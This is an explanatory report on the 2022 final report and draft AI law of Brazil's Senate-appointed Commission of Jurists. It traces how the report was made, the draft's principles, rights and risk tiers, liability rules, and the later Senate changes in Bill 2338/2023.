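# The December 2022 Final Report of Brazil's Commission of Jurists on Artificial Intelligence

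## What did the commission deliver, and how was the report made?

On 6 December 2022, a commission of 18 jurists gave the president of Brazil's Senate a 909-page report on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. Its core is a draft law of 45 articles. The draft gives rights to people affected by AI systems, including the right to an explanation of a system's decision, and places duties on the companies and public bodies that develop or use such systems. These duties are stricter for systems that could do more harm. The draft became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate has passed. According to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, was still discussing the bill in October 2026.

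### The request and the people

*Relatório Final* (Senado Federal, 2022) is the report of a temporary commission that Rodrigo Pacheco, president of Brazil's Senate, created on 17 February 2022. He asked the commission to help prepare a *substitutivo*, or substitute bill, which in Brazilian procedure is a complete new text that replaces one or more bills already under discussion. The jurists could propose a text, but they had no vote in Congress, and the senators would decide what to do with it.

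Three bills on AI were already before the Senate. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* gives their authors:

- Bill 5.051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, was pending in the Senate.
- Bill 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had passed the Chamber and awaited the Senate's decision.
- Bill 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, was pending in the Senate.

Bismarck's bill had advanced furthest. BMA Law, a Brazilian law firm, reported that some jurists and part of civil society criticised the Chamber for passing it quickly and without hearings or consultations. Bismarck, however, told the commission's first meeting that the Chamber had held several rounds of debate, and he offered the jurists the reports from them, according to the full record in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission's chair also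 referred to hearings in the Chamber, but he wanted to include a wider range of people than those hearings had.

The commission's chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for federal law outside constitutional matters. Laura Schertel Mendes served as rapporteur, the member who compiles the text and presents it. She taught civil law at the University of Brasília and was a visiting researcher at Goethe University in Frankfurt. Data protection was well represented among the other 16 members. Miriam Wimmer worked at the national data protection authority, and Danilo Doneda had worked on the subject for years and had helped write the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018. Two members, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida and Victor Marcel Pinheiro, worked for the Senate.

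The commission was made up of jurists, and on the first day its members raised the lack of other expertise. Juliano Maranhão said the subject also needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, and he expected the public hearings to supply them. Thiago Sombra saw the hearings as a protection against the members' own biases. The hearings only partly filled the gap, because they brought in technical people, such as the computer scientist Nina da Hora and Fernanda Viégas of Google, but the speakers did not draft or vote. García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação cidadã e regulação da inteligência artificial*, later analysed which sectors the speakers came from. Jamila Venturini had herself spoken on the panel about bias and discrimination.

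At the commission's first meeting, Cueva said the existence of the three bills showed that Brazil had got past its early hesitation over whether to regulate AI at all. The remaining question was how to regulate it, and the commission's answer combines two approaches that lawmakers often treat as alternatives. A rights-based approach gives affected people claims they can enforce against those who supply or use a system. For example, a person denied a loan by a bank's software could demand the reasons and contest the result. A risk-based approach sets duties according to how much harm a system could do in its context of use, so software that assesses credit would carry heavier duties of testing and documentation than a spelling checker.

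### What fills the 909 pages

The report has seven parts and five annexes, and very little of it is the commission speaking for itself.

| Part | Pages | Contents | Whose views |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9–58 | Explanatory memorandum and draft | The commission's |
| II | 58–74 | Account of the work | The commission's, on procedure |
| III | 74–128 | Public hearings, by topic | Speakers' |
| IV | 128–198 | International seminar, by topic | Speakers' |
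| V | 198–259 | Written contributions, by topic | Contributors' |
| VI | 259–336 | AI regulators in OECD countries | A study by the Senate's legislative advisers |
| VII | 336–337 | Conclusion of the work | The commission's |
| Annexes I–III | 338–880 | Extracts from the hearings and seminar; written contributions | Speakers' and contributors' |
| Annexes IV–V | 881–909 | List of contributions; table of OECD regulators | Reference material |

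The explanatory memorandum, on pages 9 to 15, is a letter to the president of the Senate, dated 6 December 2022, in which the commission defends its draft. The draft runs from page 15 to page 58. Together they make up about a twentieth of the document, and the annexes make up more than three fifths.

Parts III to V record outsiders' testimony under headings such as civil liability, bias and transparency, though they can read like a list of the commission's findings. On pages 76 and 77, for example, the lawyer Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes doubts that Brazil needs an AI bill at all, and directly after her Andriei Gutierrez, of a digital-economy trade association, argues that it does. Neither passage can be quoted as the commission's view. The memorandum and the draft set out what the commission itself wanted.

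Part VI should be read with the same caution, and its length does not match Senado Federal's account of the work. That account describes the advisers' study of 31 countries as more than 600 pages long, but the version in Part VI covers them in fewer than 80.

### From hearings to draft

The work plan had three stages: public participation, then foreign experience, then drafting. At the first meeting, commission member Bruno Bioni pointed out that the first two were for listening. The memorandum explains this emphasis by placing the draft in line with Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, and with the LGPD. It praises both laws for the open way legislators made them as well as for their content.

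The commission formally began work on 30 March 2022, when it approved its rules and plan. Members had until 8 April to propose speakers. It held hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. The twelve panels began with the definition of AI, went on to risk, discrimination and individual rights, and ended with liability and supervision. The speakers included academics, industry associations, digital-rights groups, a federal judge and staff of Google, Meta and Twitter.

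Senado Federal counts more than 50 speakers and more than 30 hours of hearings. In her review of the hearings on 18 May, Mendes counted about 60 guests and more than 20 hours, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The speaker counts are easy to reconcile because the report's own panel lists contain 60 names, but the difference in hours is harder to explain.

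The commission also accepted written contributions from anyone. It moved the deadline to 10 June and received 102, from companies, public bodies, universities, civil society groups and individuals. On 9 and 10 June it held an international seminar of seven panels with more than 20 speakers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two officials of the European Commission, which had proposed the European Union's AI law. The report's account of the seminar names only the speakers on the first five panels. A written speech by Cueva names those on the last two, which covered industry and liability.

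Drafting was the job of five subgroups, each with a coordinator:

1. Concepts, foundations and principles (Clara Iglesias Keller)
2. Rights and governance rules (Miriam Wimmer)
3. Risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment (Bruno Bioni)
4. Measures to encourage innovation (Mariana Valente)
5. Supervision and enforcement (Danilo Doneda)

The timeline at the end of Part II shows four thematic groups, but Mendes and Cueva both listed five subgroups at the December meetings. The timeline's number looks like a mistake, perhaps a confusion with the four thematic headings of the work plan. The report says the subgroups were created at the meeting of 18 May, but the transcript of that 23-minute meeting does not mention them.

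The original term was 120 days, and Mendes had planned to finish on 12 August. On 14 July Pacheco added 120 days, which moved the deadline to 7 December. At the end, one member, Fabrício de Mota Alves, put the length of the work at almost 240 days, about the sum of the two terms, but 251 days passed between the first meeting and the delivery. The congressional recess may explain the difference, since Mendes had said in March that the commission would suspend its activities during it.

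Most of the drafting happened out of public view. Besides a working meeting on 20 October, the report lists 13 internal meetings between June and December. Cueva acknowledged at the last meeting that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in private and very little in public. The record therefore contains hundreds of pages on what outsiders told the commission and hardly anything on what its members told each other. Internal disputes appear only occasionally. On 1 December, for example, Mendes mentioned that members had debated at length whether AI in the public sector needed its own chapter. They settled on a single provision with extra duties for the state.

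### Approval, delivery and Cueva's account

The commission approved the report at a short meeting on 1 December 2022, according to the verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Mendes summarised the draft by video link from Germany. Cueva invited comments, nobody offered any, and he asked those in favour to stay as they were. Praise followed the vote. Mendes stressed that there had been no dissent and said the members had not imagined they could reach unanimity.

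Agreeing on a draft was an achievement for this group, because Ana Frazão had predicted in March that the members would share aims but differ on how to reach them. But they had also left out some hard subjects. Maranhão explained after the vote that the draft dealt with relations among AI's suppliers, its operators and the people it affects. He left AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and how to channel investment into it, to later debates and possibly later laws.

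Cueva described the text more cautiously that day than Mendes did. He said it reflected "the consensus, or at least the average of the opinions" that the commission had gathered in its hearings, at the seminar and from academic work. Later in the same meeting, he spoke of an average opinion of the members. That claim is better supported, because all the members had a say in the text and none opposed it. The hearings were not a representative sample of Brazilian opinion, since the commission's members proposed the speakers, and the speakers disagreed. Some wanted detailed obligations, others wanted a short law of principles, and a few wanted more time.

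The outside speakers and contributors had not seen the draft. Written contributions closed in June, and Cueva said on 1 December that the document would become public only after its formal delivery, since it still needed small adjustments of form. Speakers and contributors had commented on the three earlier bills and on the subject in general, but they had no chance to give the commission their views on its own 45 articles. Filipe Medon, another member, said that the work was not finished and that public participation would continue in Congress.

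Doneda missed the vote because of illness, and he died before the delivery five days later. The commission dedicated the report to him and ended the memorandum with his words from the first meeting about keeping the human element at the centre of regulation.

On 6 December the members met once more before the ceremony with Pacheco. Cueva told them he hoped they had not erred by doing too much or too little, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day. He also said that the report justified all the political and technical choices in the draft, but the memorandum, at about seven pages, explains only the main ones and does not discuss many individual articles.

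Cueva's written speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), is undated, but he says in it that the commission will hand over the text "today", so it also dates from 6 December. Most of it lists panels and speakers. At the end, he names three pillars of the draft (the rights of affected people, the categories of risk and the governance of AI systems) and calls the proposal a balance that regulates without suffocating.

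The Senate closed the commission on 8 December. Its official record, Senado Federal (2022), shows that the Senate sent the report for publication in its gazette and ordered the report attached to the three bills.

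## What principles does the report state, and what do they require?

Article 1 of the draft would set general national rules for developing, implementing and responsibly using AI, in order to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. Article 2 lists ten foundations (*fundamentos*), and Article 3 lists twelve principles (*princípios*), which apply together with a duty of good faith.

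The ten foundations are:

1. the centrality of the human person
2. respect for human rights and democratic values
3. the free development of personality
4. environmental protection and sustainable development
5. equality, non-discrimination, plurality and respect for labour rights
6. technological development and innovation
7. free enterprise, free competition and consumer protection
8. privacy, data protection and informational self-determination, meaning people's control over the use of data about them
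9. research and development that stimulates innovation in industry and government
10. access to information and education, and public awareness of AI

The commission's wording suggests that a foundation is a reason for the law and a guide to reading it, while a principle is a standard of conduct. The commission did not explain the difference, but it wrote that AI in Brazil "has" the foundations, while its development and use "shall observe" the principles. For example, free competition is only a foundation, so a hospital that uses diagnostic software has no duty to promote it. The hospital does have to respect transparency, which is a principle. The division is not strict, since non-discrimination and sustainable development are on both lists.

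The foundations also include commercial freedom alongside human rights. In the memorandum, the commission wrote that protecting rights and creating new economic value can coexist, and it presented the two lists as a way to harmonise them. But neither list ranks its items, so a court would have to decide how to weigh innovation against privacy when they conflict.

### The twelve principles

Mendes read out the principles on 1 December and said that all systems would have to follow them, according to the verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022). The table groups the principles by subject and lists their numbers in Article 3 and the main articles that apply them.

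| Subject | Principles | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Social benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (I) | None of its own |
| Human control | Freedom to decide and choose (II); human participation throughout a system's life, with effective supervision (III) | 10, 11, 14, 20 |
| Equality | Non-discrimination (IV); justice, equity and inclusion (V) | 12, 20, 21 |
| Openness | Transparent, explainable, understandable and auditable systems (VI); decisions that others can trace to a responsible person or organisation (IX) | 7, 8, 20, 26 |
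| Reliability | Reliable, robust and secure systems (VII) | 19, 20 |
| Challenge and redress | Due process, with a chance to contest a decision and to answer the other side (VIII); accountability and full reparation of damage (X) | 9, 10, 27 |
| Avoiding harm | Prevention, precaution and the reduction of systemic risks, including those from unintended uses (XI); doing no harm, and keeping methods proportionate to legitimate purposes (XII) | 24, 30 |

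The report's first principle repeats a heading in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD's text also calls for traceability, a capacity for human determination, and a way for people to challenge a system's results. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, list the OECD's recommendations among the report's sources and note that Bill 21/2020 also used them. The OECD only recommends what those who build or run AI "should" do, but the commission wrote several of the same ideas into enforceable articles.

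### From principle to duty

Articles 9 and 10 make contestability a personal right. People may contest a system's decision, recommendation or prediction if it has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests, and they may ask for a human review. Article 9 also covers decisions based on inferences that used data unsuitable for the purpose, used statistically unreliable methods, or did not adequately consider the person's individual characteristics. The last ground is demanding because many systems work by judging a person from data about similar people.

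The draft makes explainability both a right and a design duty. Article 8 lets an affected person ask for the criteria, procedures and main factors behind a result. The answer must be free, understandable and ready within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. Article 20 requires suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to take technical measures that make results explainable, while respecting trade secrets. Article 8 also applies to lower-risk systems, which have no such design duty, so a company could have to explain a result from a system that wasn't designed to be explainable.

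Article 24 mentions precaution by name. It governs the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of risks and mitigations that is required for high-risk systems. The assessment normally covers known and foreseeable risks. If a system could cause effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, paragraph 2 requires the assessors to consider "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence as well. For example, they could not ignore early, unconfirmed reports that a diagnostic system misses a fatal disease in some patients.

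This is a modest form of precaution, because assessors must consider weak evidence but the paragraph does not specify how much weight to give it or when to keep a system off the market. Article 21 is stricter with public bodies, which must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks the assessment identified.

The principle of full reparation has the most direct legal effect. Article 27 requires a supplier or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. The duty covers financial and moral damage, both individual and collective. The system's level of risk determines what a victim has to prove. Article 28 releases suppliers and operators from liability if they prove that they did not circulate, use or profit from the system, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond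 their control.

Medon said on 1 December that the members had wanted to avoid "shields of immunity". According to Palhares and Villela, the members were not unanimous on how to treat liability, partly because other laws, such as the consumer code, already had rules on it. This seems to conflict with Mendes's statement that there had been no dissent, unless the members disagreed during drafting and then accepted a common text.

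Good faith is separate from the twelve principles, but it also has practical effects. Article 9 lets people contest decisions based on inferences that violate objective good faith, a standard of fair conduct that does not depend on the company's intent. The authority must also consider an offender's good faith when it sets a penalty.

The principle of doing no harm is weaker because, outside Article 3, it appears by name only in Article 30, which describes governance programmes that companies may choose to adopt. Article 36 penalises infringements of the law's "norms" but does not specify whether these include the principles, so it is unclear whether the authority could punish a breach of a principle alone.

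### Do the environment and labour rights get any protection?

Jobs and the environment are both among the draft's foundations, but Maranhão left AI's effects on them to later debate. According to Senado Federal, he said they belonged to Brazil's AI strategy. The draft still addresses them indirectly, because Article 32 gives the competent authority the task of promoting that strategy, but this falls to government and puts no duty on companies.

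The clearest environmental duty is in Article 31, which requires suppliers and operators to report serious security incidents, including those that gravely damage the environment. The authority can then order them to reverse or limit the effects. Article 27 could also help after harm has occurred, because it covers collective damage, and pollution can harm many people at once. However, no article requires companies to measure or disclose their systems' energy and water use, and the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list do not include environmental harm.

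Workers have more protection because Article 17 classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, allocate tasks, or monitor performance and behaviour. Such systems would need testing, documentation and an impact assessment, and a worker could contest a dismissal that software had recommended. These duties protect workers from unfair decisions about their jobs, but not from losing those jobs to lawful automation.

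The commission had heard about this wider problem at the June seminar, where Christian Troncoso called AI's potential impact on the workforce a fundamental question for it to consider, and Christina Montgomery of IBM said she expected every job to change. The OECD had also advised governments to support displaced workers and ensure a fair transition. Maranhão's account of the scope is therefore accurate for employment as a whole, but it understates how the draft would affect the workplace itself.

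Article 14 also relies on the foundations. It bans AI that uses subliminal techniques, or exploits the vulnerabilities of specific groups, to induce people to behave in ways that harm their health or safety or that go "against the foundations of this law". On a literal reading, this covers a system that subliminally induces people to damage the environment. But the foundations are so broad that a company would struggle to know in advance what else the ban covers.

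### What counts as AI, and who answers for it

All of these principles and duties depend on the definition of an AI system in Article 4. Mendes said the commission drew inspiration from various proposals, laws and international documents. The definition shares much with the OECD's 2019 wording but adds several elements.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | Article 4 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| System | Machine-based | Computational |
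| Autonomy | Varying levels | Different degrees |
| Objectives | Defined by humans | A given set, without specifying who defines them |
| Method | Not specified | Infers how to reach the objectives, using machine learning and/or logic and knowledge representation |
| Input | Not specified | Data from machines or humans |
| Output | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that may influence the virtual or real environment |

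The most important addition is the method, which includes both machine learning, which finds patterns in data, and systems based on logic and knowledge representation, which apply facts and rules that people have encoded. By including both, the commission chose the wider scope in a dispute among its guests, which the Senado Federal recorded. Courtney Lang wanted the law to focus on software that learns, while Eike Gräf of the European Commission wanted it to cover more because other kinds of software can also be opaque and complex. Crisleine Yamaji had warned at the hearings that a very broad definition would create uncertainty about systems that banks had used for years, and the commission's choice does not remove that concern.

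Stuart Russell objected to starting from a definition of AI. He asked the seminar to imagine two systems that make identical decisions, only one of which uses AI methods, and questioned whether a law should regulate just that one. He cared about whether an automated system was making a prediction or decision. Mireille Hildebrandt similarly said that a spreadsheet is not AI in itself, but a complex one that calculates who can get insurance may discriminate. The draft is open to Russell's objection because its definition of AI depends on the methods a system uses. A simple scoring table might fall outside the law even if it rejected the same loan applicants as a machine-learning system.

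The wording about inference and the two methods is close to the definition that EU governments were negotiating for their own AI law. They were still revising that definition in October 2022, when the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the governments adopted a common position on 6 December. The Brazilian commission delivered its report the same day.

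Unlike the EU governments' definition, the commission's did not list content among a system's outputs, so it is uncertain whether the draft covers software that only generates images or text. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, partly because of generative AI.

Article 4 also identifies who must carry out the duties. A supplier develops a system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or use it in a service it provides, under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges for it. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, for example, the bank is the operator and the software company is the supplier.

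Some foreign texts call the bank in this example a "user". Mendes explained that the commission avoided the word because Brazilians always understand a user to be the consumer or end user. Readers might then have thought that the duties fell on the loan applicant. The draft calls applicants and others in their position "affected persons". Article 4 does not define that term, although the rights in the next chapter depend on it.

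### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 4 defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, that has the purpose or effect of denying or limiting people's equal enjoyment of their rights because of personal characteristics. Examples include race, gender, sexual orientation, social class, age, disability, religion and political opinion. Because an effect is enough, a victim would not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

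Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a personal characteristic, as when a system rejects applicants because they are black. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule, practice or criterion that looks neutral but can put members of a particular group at a disadvantage. For example, a recruitment system that gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment history would disadvantage women who had stopped work to care for children, even though the criterion does not mention sex. This would be indirect discrimination unless the criterion had a reasonable and legitimate justification that respected the right to equality.

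Article 12 bans systems that could lead to direct or indirect discrimination, or to "illegal or abusive" discrimination, which the draft does not define. The article still allows different treatment for a demonstrated and legitimate reason, such as when a medical system considers age when estimating the risk of a disease.

The memorandum attributes these definitions to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022 with the status of a constitutional amendment, ranking it above ordinary law. The convention deals with racism, but the commission applied its concepts to other characteristics too, such as gender and disability. In the memorandum, the commission justified special attention to vulnerable groups by describing Brazil as a country of structural inequalities, with racism central among them.

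### Doneda's appeal to human centrality

In the memorandum's closing passage, Doneda said that "the centrality of the human element must be emphasised in all its aspects". He then said that the commission should look for solutions that encourage people to adopt AI while reducing risks and providing legal certainty. He thought that using AI might even be necessary.

Human centrality is the first of the ten foundations, and Article 11 applies it most strictly. If a system's decisions could have irreversible effects or endanger someone's life or physical safety, people must be meaningfully involved and make the final decision. Article 10 makes an exception when human review is provably impossible, but Article 11 does not. This is a problem for driverless cars, which Article 17 permits as high-risk systems even when they could injure people. A car that has to brake within a fraction of a second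 cannot wait for a person to decide, and the draft does not explain how the car's supplier could comply with Article 11.

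## How does the draft combine rights with levels of risk?

Under the draft, a person's rights depend on how a system affects that person, while the duties of suppliers and operators depend mainly on the system's purpose. In the memorandum that Senado Federal published with the draft, the commission described the rights and duties as symmetrical. However, a person seriously affected by a system outside the high-risk list can still contest its result, even though the duties specific to high-risk systems don't apply.

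Two systems show the difference. One scores loan applicants for a bank, which bought it from a software company. The other recommends songs on a streaming service, whose owner built it.

| Rule | Credit scoring | Music recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Information and explanation (Articles 7–8) | Yes | Yes |
| Contestation and human review (Articles 9–10) | Yes, for a refused loan | Rarely, for a listener |
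| Level of risk (Article 17) | High | Not high |
| General governance (Article 19) | Yes | Yes |
| Extra governance and impact assessment (Articles 20–26) | Yes | No |
| Liability (Article 27) | Strict | Presumed fault |
| Liability to consumers (Article 29) | Consumer code | Consumer code |

### Six rights for anyone affected

Article 5 lists six rights:

1. information before dealing with an AI system
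2. an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction
3. contestation of its results
4. human determination and participation in its decisions
5. non-discrimination and the correction of bias
6. privacy and data protection

Mendes told the commission on 1 December that these rights apply whatever the system's risk, according to the Senado Federal's record of the meeting. Under Article 6, people can enforce them before administrative bodies or in court, individually or collectively.

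Both the bank and the streaming service would therefore have to tell people in advance that a system is automated, what it is for and which categories of personal data it uses. A listener could also ask why the service suggested a particular song, because Article 8 does not limit the right to an explanation to important decisions.

The rights to contest a decision and have a human review it apply only when the decision has legal or significant effects, so they should cover a refused loan but not a poor song suggestion. However, a musician who lost most of her income because the recommender stopped suggesting her songs might be able to demand a review, even though the recommender is not high-risk.

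Suppose the bank refuses a loan because its records show a debt that the applicant has already paid. Under Article 8, she can ask which data the system processed, where they came from and, "when appropriate", how much weight each criterion had. She can then have the record corrected under Article 9 and request human review under Article 10. If the bank proves that human review is impossible, it must find an effective alternative that takes her arguments into account. She has no right to the loan itself, so the bank may correct the error and still refuse her.

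### Who decides the level of risk?

Under Article 13, the supplier makes the first decision. Before releasing the credit-scoring system, the software company must carry out a preliminary assessment and record the result. Mendes called this simple because the company only has to check whether its system is on the list.

Article 14 bans three uses of AI as excessive risk. Two involve inducing people to behave harmfully, one through subliminal techniques and the other by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities. The third is social scoring by public authorities, in which a universal score based on people's social behaviour or personality determines their access to goods, services and public policies. This ban covers only "illegitimate or disproportionate" scoring and does not cover private companies. The bank's credit score therefore falls outside it, even if the bank used social behaviour as data.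 Article 12's ban on discriminatory systems would still apply to the bank, because that ban covers every level of risk.

Article 15 covers continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that recognise the faces of passers-by. For public security, the police could use it only if Congress first passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in connection with an individual prosecution. The draft also limits it to three cases: crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. An official must check the match before acting on it. The commission wrote that many contributors had warned that these systems are dangerous. The requirement for a judge's order is poorly suited to crimes in progress, since the police would rarely have time to get one.

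Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk purposes: critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, the administration of justice, autonomous vehicles, health care, biometric identification, criminal investigation and public security, the analysis of crime data, investigations by administrative authorities, and migration and border control.

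Mendes said that the list was not merely illustrative, because companies needed legal certainty about what counted as high risk. Yet Article 18 requires the competent authority to update the list, and Mendes cited this task as a reason for having an authority. The two positions are compatible if she meant that courts and companies cannot add purposes on their own. But this gives companies limited certainty, because the authority can add a purpose that meets only one of nine criteria. The first criterion is large-scale use, judged partly by the number of people affected, which a popular music recommender would easily meet.

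The authority would first have to consult the public and any sector regulator, hold a hearing and analyse the regulatory impact, which would give companies some warning. Article 18 also lets the authority add to the excessive-risk list, so a body chosen by the executive could ban a use without a new law from Congress. The article mentions only new cases, which suggests that the authority could not remove credit scoring from the high-risk list.

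### Can suppliers be trusted to classify themselves?

The software company has a reason to classify its system at the lowest risk level it can, because a high-risk label brings more work and stricter liability. To counter this, the draft lets the authority reclassify a system after giving notice, order an impact assessment during an investigation, and penalise a supplier for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue preliminary assessment.

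High-risk systems that companies misclassify would be hard for the authority to find. Article 22 requires companies to send the authority their assessments of high-risk systems, but they only have to keep their assessments of other systems on file. The authority would therefore be told automatically about systems that companies had classified as high-risk, and would have to find the rest through complaints, incident reports or its own inspections. The rule for public bodies is stricter, because Article 21 requires them to publish their preliminary assessments at every level of risk.

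Credit scoring is easy to classify because Article 17 lists it. General-purpose systems are harder because they can do many different tasks. Their suppliers must include the purposes they have indicated for the system in the preliminary assessment. If a company offers a language model for writing letters and summarising documents, and a bank uses it to judge loan applications, the supplier's assessment could be honest but leave out lending, the use that matters most.

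The extra governance duties of Article 20 should still apply to the bank as operator, because Article 17 classifies systems by the purpose for which people use them. The duty to carry out an impact assessment is less certain, because Article 22 requires one when the preliminary assessment has found high risk, and the supplier makes that preliminary assessment. The bank might count as the supplier of a new system if it had built a scoring tool around the model, but the draft has no rule for an operator that only changes a system's purpose. The commission had little time to see this problem in practice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the commission approved its text.

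### What does a high-risk label require?

Article 19 requires every supplier and operator, including the streaming service, to have basic governance covering transparency, data protection, information security, bias prevention, and the proper separation of training and testing data. For credit scoring, Article 20 adds documentation throughout the system's life, automatic logs of its operation, and tests of its accuracy and robustness. It also requires an inclusive development team and measures to keep existing social bias out of the data.

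Article 20 is unusually specific about human supervision. The people who supervise the credit-scoring system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, override them and stop it. They must also know that people tend to trust automated results too much. An employee who approves every score without looking at the application would not meet this standard.

Autonomous vehicles could satisfy Article 20 if, for example, a remote operator could stop the car, but they would still conflict with Article 11. A court could treat the choice to put the car on the road as the final human decision, but the same reasoning would let almost any dangerous system comply. The draft needed either an exception for vehicles or a narrower Article 11.

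The algorithmic impact assessment has four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. For the credit score, the assessors would have to estimate how likely and serious wrongful refusals are, count the people who might suffer them, and record the system's benefits. They would also document tests for discrimination and justify any remaining risk.

The assessors must be functionally independent and have technical, scientific and legal knowledge. They may still work for the company, unless the authority requires outsiders. The assessment continues as long as the system is in use, and updates must include at least a simplified consultation with interested parties. If the bank or the software company later discovers an unexpected risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the authority and those affected.

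Article 26 makes the conclusions public, and Article 43 puts the public documents in a database run by the authority. The commission wanted this to reduce the gap between what companies know about risk and what the public knows. But trade secrets remain protected, so a rejected applicant might learn that the score had a residual risk of error without learning enough to test the company's estimate. Researchers and consumer groups would probably get more use from the database than individual applicants.

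The draft also offers companies some flexibility. They can write codes of good practice, which the authority may treat as a sign of good faith when it sets penalties. They can also apply for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of an innovative system. Article 41 keeps participants liable for any harm to others during the trial, so a bank testing a new way to score applicants would be liable for any harm the test caused them.

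### Liability and fines

Under Article 27, the supplier or operator of a high-risk or banned system is strictly liable. A victim has to show that the system caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. For other systems, the supplier or operator is presumed to be at fault and can escape liability by proving otherwise.

This difference would matter less to consumers, because Article 29 leaves harm to them under Brazil's consumer code, whose liability Mendes described as strict and joint. If both are consumers, a loan applicant and a music subscriber could therefore rely on strict liability despite the different risk levels. The code may even be better for the applicant, because joint liability lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of those liable, whereas Article 27 makes each high-risk supplier or operator liable for its share of the damage. The draft's distinction would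 matter most to people who are not harmed as consumers, such as a job applicant or the musician who lost her income.

The authority can also fine companies, up to 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes, and never more than R$50 million per infraction:

*maximum fine = the smaller of 2% of revenue and R$50 million*

A banking group with revenue of R$1 billion could be fined up to 2% of that, or R$20 million. At R$5 billion, 2% would be R$100 million, so the R$50 million limit applies. The limit takes effect at R$2.5 billion, and above that the maximum fine becomes a smaller share of revenue. For a group with revenue of R$100 billion, it would be 0.05%.

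Several infractions could lead to several fines, but the draft does not explain how to count infractions. A large bank would probably fear having its system suspended more than a fine, since it might have to stop automated lending. For banned systems, Article 36 requires at least a fine and, for companies, a partial or total suspension of activities.

### What did the Senate change?

Pacheco turned the draft into Bill 2338/2023, which also had 45 articles in nine chapters. A temporary committee of senators then examined it, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes (2024) wrote in *Parecer* that the bill largely used the jurists' text. The committee heard 83 speakers in 14 sessions in October and November 2023, and senators proposed well over a hundred amendments.

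Gomes's late 2024 rewrite, in *Complementação de Voto*, largely replaced the two triggers with one. Everyone affected kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems had the rights to explanation, contestation and human review. Gomes also removed "relevant legal effects" as a test for the stronger rights and duties, arguing that this would increase legal certainty. The musician in the earlier example would lose her right to contest the recommender, however badly it affected her.

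| Subject | Commission's draft | Gomes's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Good practice, though authorities may demand it |
| Credit scoring | High risk by name | No entry of its own |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | High risk | Banned |
| Remote biometric identification in public | Separate federal law and court order for public security | Banned, with four exceptions in the bill |
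| Human control | Final human decision where life is at risk | Supervision, unless impossible or disproportionately difficult |
| Change of purpose | No specific rule | Whoever changes the purpose takes on the developer's duties |

The rewrite is stricter on some police uses but more lenient with most companies. Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the preliminary assessment because he considered it important for classifying risk, yet he accepted another making it voluntary. His reason for removing large-scale use from the criteria for high risk is also weak. He argued that most AI systems use large volumes of data, but the commission's criterion concerned how many people a system affected.

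Credit scoring shows how merging the triggers could reduce people's rights. The rewrite kept essential private services on the high-risk list, so a regulator could decide that access to credit was one of them. If it decided otherwise, a rejected applicant would lose the bill's rights to an explanation, contestation and human review. The LGPD would still let her request a review of a decision about her credit profile, but only if it was made solely by automated processing. The commission's draft also covered decisions in which a person had taken part.

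The rewrite added a definition of general-purpose AI based on training with large datasets and the ability to do many different tasks. These systems would have additional duties if they posed a "systemic risk", meaning a significant impact on fundamental rights. The rewrite also defined generative AI as models that create or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Systems that generate such content would have to attach an identifier so that people could check its origin, although artists could put the notice in a work's credits or metadata. Gomes rejected an amendment on safety measures for AI that converses with users and suggested a separate law after more debate.

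The senators changed the text again before passing it. The rewrite had classed some large-scale content recommendation as high-risk when it threatened fundamental rights, which might have covered a streaming service in exceptional cases. But the committee's final text left social-media algorithms off the high-risk list, according to ANPR (2024), the association of Brazil's federal prosecutors. Brasil de Fato, a news site, reported that Gomes also removed the integrity of information from the criteria for high risk at the opposition's request.

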